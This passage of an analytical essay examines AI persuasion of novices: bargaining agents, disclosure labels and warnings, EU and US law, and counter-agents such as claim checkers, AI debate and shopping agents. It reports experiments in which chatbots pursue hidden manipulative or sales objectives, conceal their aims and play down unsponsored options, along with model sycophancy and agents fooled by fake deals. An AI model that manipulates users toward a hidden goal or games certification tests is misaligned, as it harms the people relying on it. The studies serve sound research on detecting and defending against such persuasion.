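People can't easily learn from this kind of loss. Anthropic could measure it only because it ran the same market several times and compared the prices. A price of $92 looks satisfactory to the jam maker, which wanted at least $90 and doesn't know that the chain would have paid $110 or that a different agent would have got $100. A small firm is unlikely to complain about a price that seems fair, whatever legal protection it has against unfair terms.

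AI could in some ways make access to bargaining skill more equal. A small firm can't afford a team of professional negotiators, but it may be able to afford the same general-purpose model that its customer uses. It is less likely to be able to afford the preparation for a negotiation. Liang and Xu advise companies to test their agent against the other side's model before relying on it. If such testing costs $10,000, a chain with 5,000 supply contracts pays $2 per contract, while the jam maker pays the full $10,000 for its only one.

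## Disclosure, warnings and legal duties

Most of the rules that lawmakers have written for chatbots require some kind of disclosure. Disclosure is cheap, and it leaves people free to decide for themselves. But a business can disclose several different things, and they supply different kinds of knowledge. The radiator shop could have its chatbot tell the novice any of these:

| What she learns | Example | Knowledge it supplies |
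|---|---|---|
| The speaker is an AI | "I'm an AI assistant" | Persuasion knowledge: who is talking |
| Someone is paying | "A parts maker pays us to recommend its radiators" | Persuasion knowledge: a possible motive |
| The AI is trying to persuade her | "I have instructions to sell this job for $510" | Persuasion knowledge: the motive and the aim |
| What the pitch leaves out | "Garages nearby charge about $365" | Market knowledge |

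Only telling the customer the going rate would make up for what she doesn't know. Knowing it would save her $145 even if she trusted the chatbot completely, so the shop has a strong reason not to disclose it. In theory, she could treat the shop's silence about other garages as a bad sign, but people often fail to do that.

Researchers have tested telling people about the AI, the payment and the attempt to persuade, but none of the experiments described here tested telling them what a chatbot had left out.

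### Telling people that it is an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. They told some people that an expert AI model had written the message and others that a human policy expert had. The rest saw no label.

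The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed that by only 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), although 94.6% of those who saw the label believed it. The word "expert" in the label may have made the AI more persuasive, so a plainer label might have a slightly larger effect.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a label in live conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that spoke for a campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent one before and during the conversation.

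People probably learned nothing new from the label, since 98% or 99% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI. But this can't be the whole explanation. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, only 31% of the people who saw an unlabelled message thought an AI had written it, yet telling others that an AI had written it still made no difference. People seem to judge a well-argued case much the same way whoever makes it.

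### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group the same label plus a warning that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion. The warning named the policy the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and revealed that it had been told to hide its aim. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two. People argued back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier and did not cut the conversation short.

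Orchinik and Rand tested a more general warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's starting view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle. Before the conversation, some people read a warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

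The warning cut the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Some people in the Grok experiment also learned which side the AI would argue for, and this made no detectable difference. The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general.

The 48% is a rough figure because it averages percentages from experiments with different scales and topics. In points out of 100, the warning reduced movement by 1.8 in the housing experiment and by a little over 3 in the other. Orchinik and Rand also had no group that talked to a neutral AI, so some of the movement may be ordinary inconsistency in people's answers. A warning can't reduce that inconsistency, so it may have cut the persuasion itself by more than half.

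If a general warning works as well as a specific one, schools and consumer groups could give it without the persuader's help. But participants read the general warning immediately before the conversation, and it might be much less effective after a month.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether warnings about bias make ChatGPT less persuasive. The participants were 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view, with instructions not to invent evidence. Participants who first read a warning that AI systems may have biases despite their developers' efforts changed their minds as much as those who read nothing. Persuasion fell by 28% among those who instead read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed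 and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

The warnings that described a motive or an opponent worked, but the notice that described a flaw did not. The persuasion knowledge model would predict this difference, because learning that a speaker sometimes makes mistakes gives people no particular reason to argue back.

### Why the bookshop warning did so little

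The shoppers in the eBook experiment also received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, but most still chose a sponsored book. Chance can't explain the whole contrast with politics. Without steering, shoppers would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so the persuasive chatbot added about 41 percentage points. Halving that effect would have lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by about 21 points. With the warning and labels, it fell by 5.7 points, and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was 15.2.

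People might resist a persuader they have been warned about only when it attacks something they believe, and few shoppers begin with a belief about which novel is best. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assigned policies at random, so their chatbot often argued for something people already favoured. But among people who had started out opposed to the policy, they found no evidence that the warning provoked more anger or more counterarguments.

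Another possibility is that a choice is harder to shift than a rating. If a chatbot makes the sponsored book seem $2 better than the next one, a warning that halves the chatbot's influence leaves the book $1 ahead, and the shopper still picks it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar pattern in its review of earlier research, in which disclosure changes people's opinion of AI-generated content more readily than what they select or share. However, the results from DiGiuseppe and Robison don't fit this well. The share of people who completely abandoned their original view fell from 34.4% to 22.1% after the strongest warning, a relative drop of 36%, so a warning can affect all-or-nothing outcomes too.

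The chatbots themselves probably did little to counteract the label. Salvi and colleagues found that the chatbots occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, but otherwise used almost the same tactics with and without labels.

Two explanations are more plausible. The first is that the wording disclosed only that the chatbot would promote some books, not that it might play down the others, which was the tactic that best predicted shoppers' choices. The second, which Salvi and colleagues suspect, is that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's arguments. Only 40% of the warned shoppers reported any bias.

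The other explanation is that shoppers had no earlier opinion or independent information to rely on. Someone who distrusts a political chatbot can keep the opinion she had before, but a shopper who distrusts the bookshop's chatbot still has to choose a book, and almost everything she knows about the five on offer came from the chatbot. An experiment could test the two explanations by warning some shoppers about unfair criticism and giving others a neutral description of every book. If shoppers mainly lack other information, the neutral descriptions will help more than the warnings, and warnings will help novices least in any market.

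### When a warning leaves people less accurate

A warning that reduces persuasion also reduces learning. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT was correcting what most economists would consider mistakes, so participants who read that it was biased against them ended up wrong more often.

The quiz experiment with Claude gives an idea of the trade-off. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. If s is the share of questions on which it argues for the wrong answer, its average effect on accuracy is

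12.2 × (1 − s) − 15.1 × s

A warning that halved Claude's influence in both directions would make people more accurate only if Claude were wrong more than about 45% of the time. Warning people about every chatbot would do harm if most chatbots give good advice. A warning on a chatbot that has been instructed to mislead is much easier to justify.

Losing good advice is likely to hurt novices more than experts, since novices have more to learn from it. Experts may also be able to doubt only the claims that deserve it. A mechanic who reads that a chatbot is being used to sell him something can still accept its explanation of a pressure test while rejecting the price it quotes. A novice can't judge the two separately, so he has to discount both or neither.

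### Whether disclosure helps the informed more

We have little direct evidence on whether AI labels affect experts and novices differently. Gallegos and colleagues tested whether the label's effect varied with people's prior knowledge of the policy, education or experience with AI, and found no differences. Age was the only trait that mattered, with older people responding less well to the AI label than to the human one. Because the label affected hardly anyone, we can't learn much from this study about who would benefit from an effective one.

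DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning worked, and they found no evidence that its effect depended on how much people said they knew about the topic. But self-ratings are a poor measure of knowledge, and the experiment could easily have missed a difference. The strongest warning left people's agreement with their original view 0.34 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. If half the participants had high knowledge and half had low, the experiment could reliably detect a difference in the warning's effect between the two groups only if it were about 0.48 points or more, which is larger than the effect of the strongest warning itself.

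Neither Orchinik and Rand nor Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report results by topic knowledge. If their warnings halved persuasion for everyone, the absolute gap between novices and experts would halve too. A warning about motives could help novices more than experts, because experts have other defences. But acting on a warning often takes further knowledge, such as where to find a second quote.

### When disclosure makes the advice worse

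The persuader may also react to a disclosure. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with human advisers in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they could see only briefly from a distance, with help from an adviser who had examined it closely. Some advisers were paid more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Advisers who were paid more for high guesses exaggerated more when they had to disclose that incentive. The guessers discounted the advice, but not enough, so they did worse than guessers who weren't told of the conflict, and the advisers earned more.

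Cain and colleagues offered two reasons why advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure. Advisers who expect people to discount their advice may exaggerate to make up for it, and some may feel that a person who has had fair warning can look after themselves. This can leave the listener worse off. Suppose that without disclosure an adviser adds $3 to an honest figure and the listener subtracts nothing. If the adviser adds $8 after disclosure and the more sceptical listener subtracts $4, the listener's estimate is $4 too high instead of $3.

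The AI experiments mostly couldn't detect whether a persuader would push harder in response to a warning, because the researchers kept the persuader the same. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had no information about whether the person had seen a warning. The bookshop chatbots did have information about the labels and barely changed their tactics, which is mildly reassuring. But the business behind a chatbot could rewrite its instructions to make it push harder if a compulsory warning halved a campaign's effect.

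### What EU law requires

Two articles of the EU's AI Act bear directly on persuasion. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation with the same result. Article 50 requires companies that provide chatbots to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI.

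| Rule | Whom it protects | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Anyone | Has applied since 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 50, on chatbots | Anyone who talks to one | Has applied since 2 August 2026 |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Consumers | In force |
| Digital Fairness Act | Consumers | Proposed on 11 November 2026 |
| Directive (EU) 2019/633 | Smaller suppliers of food | In force |

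In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material to Article 5. The bans took effect on 2 December and don't apply to persuasion.

Article 5 would probably not help the radiator customer. A $145 overpayment is unlikely to count as significant harm, and the article's list of vulnerabilities does not include ignorance of repair prices, which even young, healthy and well-off people can have.

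Article 50 applies much more widely but has much lighter requirements. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that neither a notice buried in the terms and conditions nor a vague reference to an "assistant" is sufficient. One prominent notice is usually enough, though riskier uses, such as financial advice and insurance, will probably need reminders as well. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

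Companies do not have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI when this is obvious. The Commission wants this exception read narrowly, but accepts that a professional audience may be better informed. This could be a problem if companies mistake expertise in another field for knowledge of AI, since a sales manager with 30 years of experience may know very little about AI.

Article 50 therefore requires the kind of disclosure that made no difference in the experiments. The requirement may still prevent impersonation, especially by AI voices on the telephone. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr would add a duty to disclose a chatbot's aim and instructions. They point to the EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, which does not cover chatbots, as a better model because it requires advertisers to label political advertisements and name the sponsor.

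Consumer law goes further in some respects. According to the European Commission, traders may not mislead consumers about a product's main characteristics, whether by what they say or by what they leave out, and they must provide certain information before a sale. EU law also requires them to disclose paid placement in search results. But a garage does not have to tell customers what other garages charge, so the law still leaves novices without the market knowledge they most need.

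The Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would keep the substance of the old rules and add nearly twenty new obligations. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the Act would give consumers strong protection against AI agents and personalised prices, two of the main ways an AI seller could exploit novices.

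### US state laws

Several American states have their own rules, most of which also focus on whether the speaker is an AI. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A clear disclosure is enough to comply. Utah passed a law in 2024 that requires businesses to disclose their use of AI when a customer asks. Maine adopted a rule in 2025 against chatbots that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are human.

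In 2025, New York took a different approach by requiring businesses to tell consumers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. This addresses the danger of tailored offers more directly, because consumers learn that someone else may be paying less, though not how much less. The requirement would not cover a chatbot that charges everyone the same price but recommends a needless repair only to novices.

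### What small suppliers have instead

Most of these protections apply only to consumers. A family firm that sells jam to a supermarket is a business, and businesses generally have to protect their own interests.

Article 50 is an exception, because it protects any human who talks to an AI, including one acting for a company. The Commission's guidelines mention AI agents that negotiate or conclude contracts. These agents must disclose that they are AI and whom they represent. If the jam maker has her own agent negotiate for her, the supermarket's agent need not disclose anything to it, because the rule doesn't cover exchanges between machines unless the output is meant to reach a person.

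EU law also protects businesses from misleading advertising, and Directive (EU) 2019/633 protects suppliers of farm and food products from larger buyers. It covers suppliers with a turnover of up to €350 million when the buyer is in a higher turnover band. It bans practices such as late payment, last-minute cancellation of orders for perishable goods, one-sided changes to a contract, and retaliation against suppliers who complain. Suppliers who report a buyer can ask the authorities to keep their identity secret.

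The directive would cover the jam maker but not a maker of car parts. It regulates how buyers treat suppliers, not the prices they pay, so a supermarket whose chatbot got jam for $92 a crate would not have broken its rules, even if the supermarket would have paid $110. The directive also would not have stopped the payment terms in Walmart's Canadian pilot, which averaged 35 days, because its limit for products that keep, such as jam, is 60 days. The limit for fresh fruit is 30 days.

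### Duties that don't rely on the customer

Lawmakers could instead place duties on the persuader, which would protect people who never notice a label. Finance already has such duties. EU rules require investment advisers to ask about a client's knowledge, finances and goals, and to recommend only suitable products. American brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they make a recommendation.

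Suitability rules would prevent a chatbot from selling an unnecessary water pump, but they do little about price, since the radiator repair suits the novice's car even at $510. The rules also require the seller to find out how much the customer knows, which is the information it needs to exploit her. A duty of loyalty is stronger, since a loyal adviser would have to mention the garage that charges $365. But that duty makes sense only for someone who claims to be on the other party's side, so it wouldn't suit a supermarket's buyer dealing with a jam maker.

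Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from sales, and their results show roughly how much this could achieve. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% of shoppers chose a sponsored one, compared with 61.2% when it tried to persuade them. A rule that let advertisers pay for position but not for wording would remove about 34 of the 41 points that persuasion added, about six times as much as the label and warning did. This works best for platforms that sell advertising, because a shop that wants to sell its own most profitable product has no outside sponsor to separate.

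One possible safeguard is to limit the length and speed of AI messages, given the finding that AI loses its lead over champion debaters when it has to write as briefly and slowly as they do. But the AI would still be as persuasive as a champion debater and far cheaper to employ, so the limit would not protect people from cheap, large-scale persuasion. It would also shorten honest explanations, which novices need most. For example, a chatbot limited to 50-word replies might cut the caveats rather than the sales pitch.

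### Cost, free speech and enforcement

Businesses object to the cost of new rules. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) presents the Computer & Communications Industry Association's argument that the proposal duplicates existing law just after the Commission promised to cut red tape. The overlap is partly deliberate, since the proposal re-enacts the old directive. But every new obligation costs a small firm more per customer than a large one, so a duty meant to protect novices could hurt small businesses that can't afford lawyers.

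Disclosure also harms honest persuaders. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who learned of the chatbot's aim considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against the campaign. A health department required to disclose that its chatbot aims to encourage vaccination would face the same reaction, while a dishonest competitor that ignored the rule would not.

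Free speech protections are a bigger obstacle to regulating political chatbots than commercial ones. In *Zauderer* (1985), the US Supreme Court allowed states to require advertisers to include purely factual and uncontroversial information. A federal judge dismissed a retail association's free-speech challenge to New York's pricing law in October 2025. But American courts protect political speech much more strongly, so a cap on the length of a campaign's messages would be hard to defend. EU lawmakers must also justify limits on expression. When they banned AI-generated intimate images in 2026, they stressed that the bans were closely tailored, which would be difficult to claim for a general limit on persuasion.

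Enforcement may be the hardest part. A company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. But fines deter companies only if regulators catch violations. Suppose a chain of garages earns an extra $145 from each of 2,000 novices a year, for a total of $290,000. If regulators catch one chain in 20, the fine has to exceed $5.8 million to make the practice unprofitable. Few customers will complain, because most never learn that they overpaid.

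A company could also misstate its chatbot's aim, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of that aim to be binding and open to audit. Auditing may be easier with AI than with human sales staff, since one set of instructions can govern thousands of conversations. The EU's AI Office can already order companies to give it access to their AI systems and explain them, but only to enforce the AI Act. It mainly supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying model and systems that form part of very large platforms or search engines. National authorities would usually be responsible for a garage's chatbot.

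Reading the instructions won't reveal persuasion that a developer has trained into the model, but inspectors can look for it by posing as customers. In the eBook experiment, caveats were 55 percentage points more common in descriptions of books without a sponsor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large, an inspector would need about 13 descriptions of each kind. The gap was 38 points when the chatbot was told to hide what it was doing, and detecting that would take about 27 of each. An inspector can collect that many in an afternoon, while a shopper sees five books and usually notices nothing.

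## AI agents that take the weaker side's part

A warning tells a customer that a chatbot is trying to sell her something, but she still has to deal with the chatbot alone. Another approach is to give her a counter-agent, an AI system that works for the less informed side by checking claims, arguing back or bargaining. Experiments on counter-agents that check claims or argue are fairly encouraging. Agents that buy things on someone's behalf have a worse record, because sellers can fool them too.

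### When opposed advisers bring out the truth

Courts rely on the idea that two biased advocates can inform a judge better than one. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when this works for a naive decision-maker. In their model, advisers can stay silent but can't lie. A buyer who knows which facts matter and what the adviser wants may need only one biased adviser, since she can treat silence as bad news. If she lacks that knowledge, competition between advisers does not generally make up for it, but it can if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarise the condition for full disclosure, which is that at least one adviser must want the truth known, whatever it is.

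Suppose a naive buyer values a used van at its guide price of $6,000 and adjusts that figure for whatever anyone shows her. The van has a new clutch, which adds $800 to its value, and rust, which takes off $1,500. The seller's chatbot shows her the receipt for the clutch and doesn't mention the rust, so she values the van at $6,800. An adviser who earns more when she pays less would show her photographs of the rust and leave out the clutch. If she hears from both, she arrives at the correct value of $5,300 without considering either adviser's incentives. Every fact raises or lowers her estimate, so one of the advisers always gains by showing it to her. This works only if the advisers know all the facts and she understands how each one affects the price.

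Competition between AI advisers fails to protect a novice when both advisers gain from the same omission. Suppose a novice with a leaking car consults the chatbots of two garages. One recommends an original radiator and the other a cheaper copy, though both garages know that the leak comes from a $30 hose. If neither mentions the hose, each garage has an even chance of winning a radiator job that earns it $100, or $50 on average. A garage that mentioned the hose would be certain to win the job but would earn only $10, so neither does. The chatbots may argue about radiators without making any false claims, and the novice will still buy a radiator she doesn't need.

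Sellers can even get stuck withholding information when doing so costs them money. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that works well for 20% of patients, and each can publish results identifying those patients. Half of all patients buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them.

| Who publishes | Patients who buy from company 1 | Patients who buy from company 2 |
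|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 25% |
| Company 1 only | 20% | 40% |
| Both | 34% | 34% |

Both companies would sell more if both published their results, but each does better by keeping quiet, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If each company could also publish results about its rival's drug, it would gladly do so, and patients could learn everything.

Another seller's chatbot is therefore not always much help to a novice. In *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, Ispano and Schwardmann (2016) similarly concluded that neither competition nor the presence of sophisticated buyers necessarily protects buyers who read too little into a seller's silence. The novice with the leaking car needs an adviser who gains by telling her about the hose.

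### Checkers, opponents and representatives

A counter-agent could help the radiator customer with her $510 quote in three ways.

A checker reads each message from the shop's chatbot, compares it with a list of known tactics or with outside information, and flags anything suspicious. The customer then decides what to do. The checker needs almost no information about her, but it won't catch the inflated price unless it has the going rate.

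An opponent makes the best case against the shop's offer and replies when the shop's chatbot answers. The customer reads both sides and chooses. To argue usefully, the opponent has to know the customer's alternatives, such as whether she can manage without the car for a week or drive to a garage in the next town.

A representative asks her what she wants, how long she can wait and how much she would pay at most. It then collects quotes, bargains and perhaps books the repair, so she may never read a sales pitch. It needs to know far more about her than a checker or an opponent does, and some of that information could be used against her. If the shop found out that she would pay up to $510, the representative would have weakened her bargaining position.

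### Warnings from a second AI

Two experiments in 2026 tested checkers as a defence against manipulative chatbots. In one, reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some used DISARM, an interface that labels manipulative messages, highlights the manipulative wording, and explains the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. DISARM users' beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people without it.

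That is a larger reduction than the general warnings about AI persuasion achieved, perhaps because DISARM pointed to specific sentences as people read them. In interviews about an early version, people used the labels attached to messages but mostly ignored a side panel that listed every tactic used so far. One person said the labels gave a name to pressure they had already felt.

But everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so it can't show how a checker affects people's trust in an honest one. False alarms could be common. Suppose one chatbot in ten is manipulative, and a checker flags 90% of the manipulative ones and 10% of the honest ones. Half of its warnings would then be about honest chatbots, which could lead novices to reject good advice.

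*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did as well as what they noticed. Its 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used tactics such as flattery and favouring a brand. In some groups, an animated dog warned people when a separate AI checker detected a tactic. Other groups got a briefing on the tactics beforehand. Half of these groups also had to respond to questions from the checker.

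Without help, people followed the chatbot's slanted recommendations 71.7% of the time. Warnings at the right moment cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to each warning, the rate was 63.0%, not clearly different from either of the other two. The briefings had no significant effect, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

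The warnings changed people's behaviour but did not make them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Across the whole experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. People who were less susceptible to misinformation flagged more of these messages but were not significantly less likely to follow the chatbot's recommendations.

A checker that identifies tactics also doesn't teach the customer about the market. Smith and colleagues point out that someone who learns that a chatbot is manipulating her may still not know how to respond.

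### Hearing the other side

An AI agent that argues against a seller's chatbot can tell a novice some of what the seller leaves out. The best evidence comes from research on debate, which computer scientists proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less informed judge picks one, much as a novice would choose between the seller's chatbot and the opposing agent.

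In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about science fiction stories that they weren't allowed to read. The AI advisers had the full text and could quote from it, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

| What the judge had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 60% |
| One adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time | 78% |
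| Two advisers who argued for different answers | 88% |

The researchers estimate that readers with access to the whole story would get at least 89% right. Debate may therefore have closed most of the gap between people who had the information and people who didn't.

When the researchers made a lone adviser more persuasive, AI judges became less accurate, because the adviser improved most at arguing for wrong answers. But when they made both debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more. If this holds for sales, a more persuasive seller is less of a threat to a customer who has an equally persuasive agent arguing against the seller.

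These conditions were favourable, however, because the human judges had passed a training phase and could rely on genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. An opponent in the radiator case would need similar evidence, such as a link to another garage's price list.

Later studies used questions on which people already held beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with a single adviser on claims about COVID-19, using judges with strong and differing views. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers deliberately included many people who started with a false belief, for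 example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for three rounds, with no special access to the answers and no verified quotations.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but barely changed after advice from a single adviser (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Some of the gain from debate could have come from guessing. Each question had two possible answers, so judges who started at 41.3% would have risen to 50% if the debate had only confused them into guessing. With about 100 people in each condition, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing or than the 48.8% of those who heard from one adviser.

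Carro and colleagues looked at how sure people were beforehand, but didn't compare experts with novices. Less confident judges improved by about 4 points more than confident ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Combining several people's answers, with more weight given to the more confident, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate brought no further improvement.

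Unlike a checker, an opponent doubles the amount a customer has to read. It will also argue against good offers, because it is designed to oppose every offer. Someone who hears a strong case against every garage may put off a repair she needs.

### Writing on a consumer's behalf

An AI representative can help without bargaining in real time. In *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, Shin, Kim and Shin studied more than a million complaints that Americans sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau between 2015 and 2024. Many consumers began using language models to write complaints after ChatGPT appeared. Complaints that seemed to involve a language model were more likely to win relief, such as a refund, from the financial company.

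People who use a chatbot to complain may also be more persistent or have better cases. The researchers tried to correct for this statistically, and their experiments supported the idea that language models make complaints clearer and more persuasive. The benefit probably goes mostly to people who can't write a good letter themselves, which would narrow the gap between experts and novices. But part of the benefit could disappear if companies respond to how a complaint compares with others, because every complaint may soon be well written.

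### How easily agents change their minds

A seller's arguments can mislead a counter-agent that reads them. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models multiple-choice questions on professional subjects such as law and health. When a model answered correctly, they sent it three misleading messages in a row and tested it again.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55.9% to 27.3%, a loss of about half its correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, lost 97% of its correct answers. Repeating the wrong answer persuaded the smaller models about as well as evidence or logic did.

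Training a model to resist persuasion can also make it reject valid corrections. On safety questions, a version of Llama trained only to resist gave up fewer than 1% of its correct answers, but it accepted only about 1% of valid corrections. A version trained on examples of both resisting and accepting correction gave up 14% and accepted 70%. Adding a warning to the model's instructions to be cautious helped much less. As with warnings to people, resistance is useful only if the agent can still accept correction from someone who is right.

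*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested newer models as judges of 15 legal disputes on which real appeal judges had disagreed. Each AI judge decided a case from the facts alone, then received an argument for the other side, either by itself or after a reminder of its own decision. In a separate test, a strong and a weak AI advocate took opposite sides, and each argued either side of a case equally often.

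| AI judge | Changed its decision: argument alone | Changed its decision: with reminder | Stronger advocate won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% | 73% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74% | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-5 nano | 82% | 77% | 63% |

(The figures are for reasoning versions of the models, except that GPT-5 nano used minimal reasoning. The last figure for Gemini is for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro.)

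The best models were much harder than the weaker ones to persuade with a one-sided argument. More reasoning did not consistently help, and Claude changed its answer far more often when the new argument came after it had made its own decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. An agent that treated a seller's messages like its owner's could be too easily persuaded by the seller.

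Because these disputes have no agreed answer, a change of mind is not necessarily a mistake. The last column is more worrying, because the stronger advocate won about seven in ten cases even with the best judges. If only the merits of a case mattered, each advocate would win half the time. A customer who has an AI judge decide between the seller's chatbot and an AI arguing for her could therefore lose because her AI is the weaker advocate.

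GPT-5 nano appears neutral in the last column only because it could barely tell good arguments from bad ones. It changed its decision in 58% of trials when the researchers reversed the order of the two sides, compared with between 11% and 18% for the leading models in the table.

A model's size doesn't reliably predict how well it resists pressure either. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) put six older models under repeated pressure, and a small version of Alibaba's Qwen held out better than one ten times as large. The models were easiest to mislead on medical questions, a subject on which many people need advice.

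### Fake deals

Shopping agents face sellers who lie to them directly. In *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) reports on nine models that made 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. The 37% is an average, and Claude Opus never bought the fake deal. A year earlier, Microsoft and Arizona State University had built a simulated market with 100 buyer agents and 300 seller agents. According to Sumsub (2025), dishonest sellers easily fooled the buyer agents, which also tended to take the first acceptable offer instead of comparing many.

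An agent that sometimes falls for fake deals can still be worth having. Suppose it saves its owner $10 per shopping trip by comparing prices and loses her $60 whenever it falls for a fake. If it meets a fake on one trip in ten and falls for 37% of them, the fakes cost her an average of $2.22 per trip, leaving her almost $8 ahead. If it met a fake on every trip, she would lose an average of about $12 per trip. Sellers have a reason to produce more fakes as more people use agents that fall for them.

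Expertise helps here only if the owner looks at what the agent is about to buy. Someone who knows what a good drill costs will question an offer at a tenth of the price, while a novice may be pleased with the bargain. If the agent buys without asking, neither of them can question the offer first.

### Who would provide the agents

In *Agentic Inequality* (2025), Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues warn that AI agents could create a new kind of inequality, in which people differ in whether they have agents, how good those agents are and how many they can run. The worry applies to any plan to protect novices with counter-agents, because a seller can buy agents too.

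Economists are somewhat more hopeful. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that agents could greatly reduce the cost of searching, communicating and making contracts, which is high for a buyer who doesn't know the market. But they expect new problems, including congestion when agents can send inquiries almost for free, and sellers who make their prices harder to compare. Much depends on whether an agent works across many platforms or belongs to the one where the customer is shopping.

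A government could provide everyone with a basic agent, which might help even people who don't use it. The radiator shop with a single price charges $365 instead of $510 once more than about 69% of its customers know the going rate. Suppose 40% already know it, and half of the others use the agent to look it up. Then 70% know the rate, and the shop lowers its price for everyone. The remaining novices save $145 each without using the agent. They would lose this benefit if the shop tailored its price to each customer.

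Even if novices had a public agent, a large company could still pay for a better one. A public agent would also be easy to exploit, because sellers could practise against it thousands of times until they found what worked. Certifying private agents would avoid dependence on a single system. Inspectors could test each agent with fake deals and one-sided arguments, then publish the results so that novices could judge its quality, which they can't do now. The tests would have to change constantly, or developers would train their agents to do little more than pass them.

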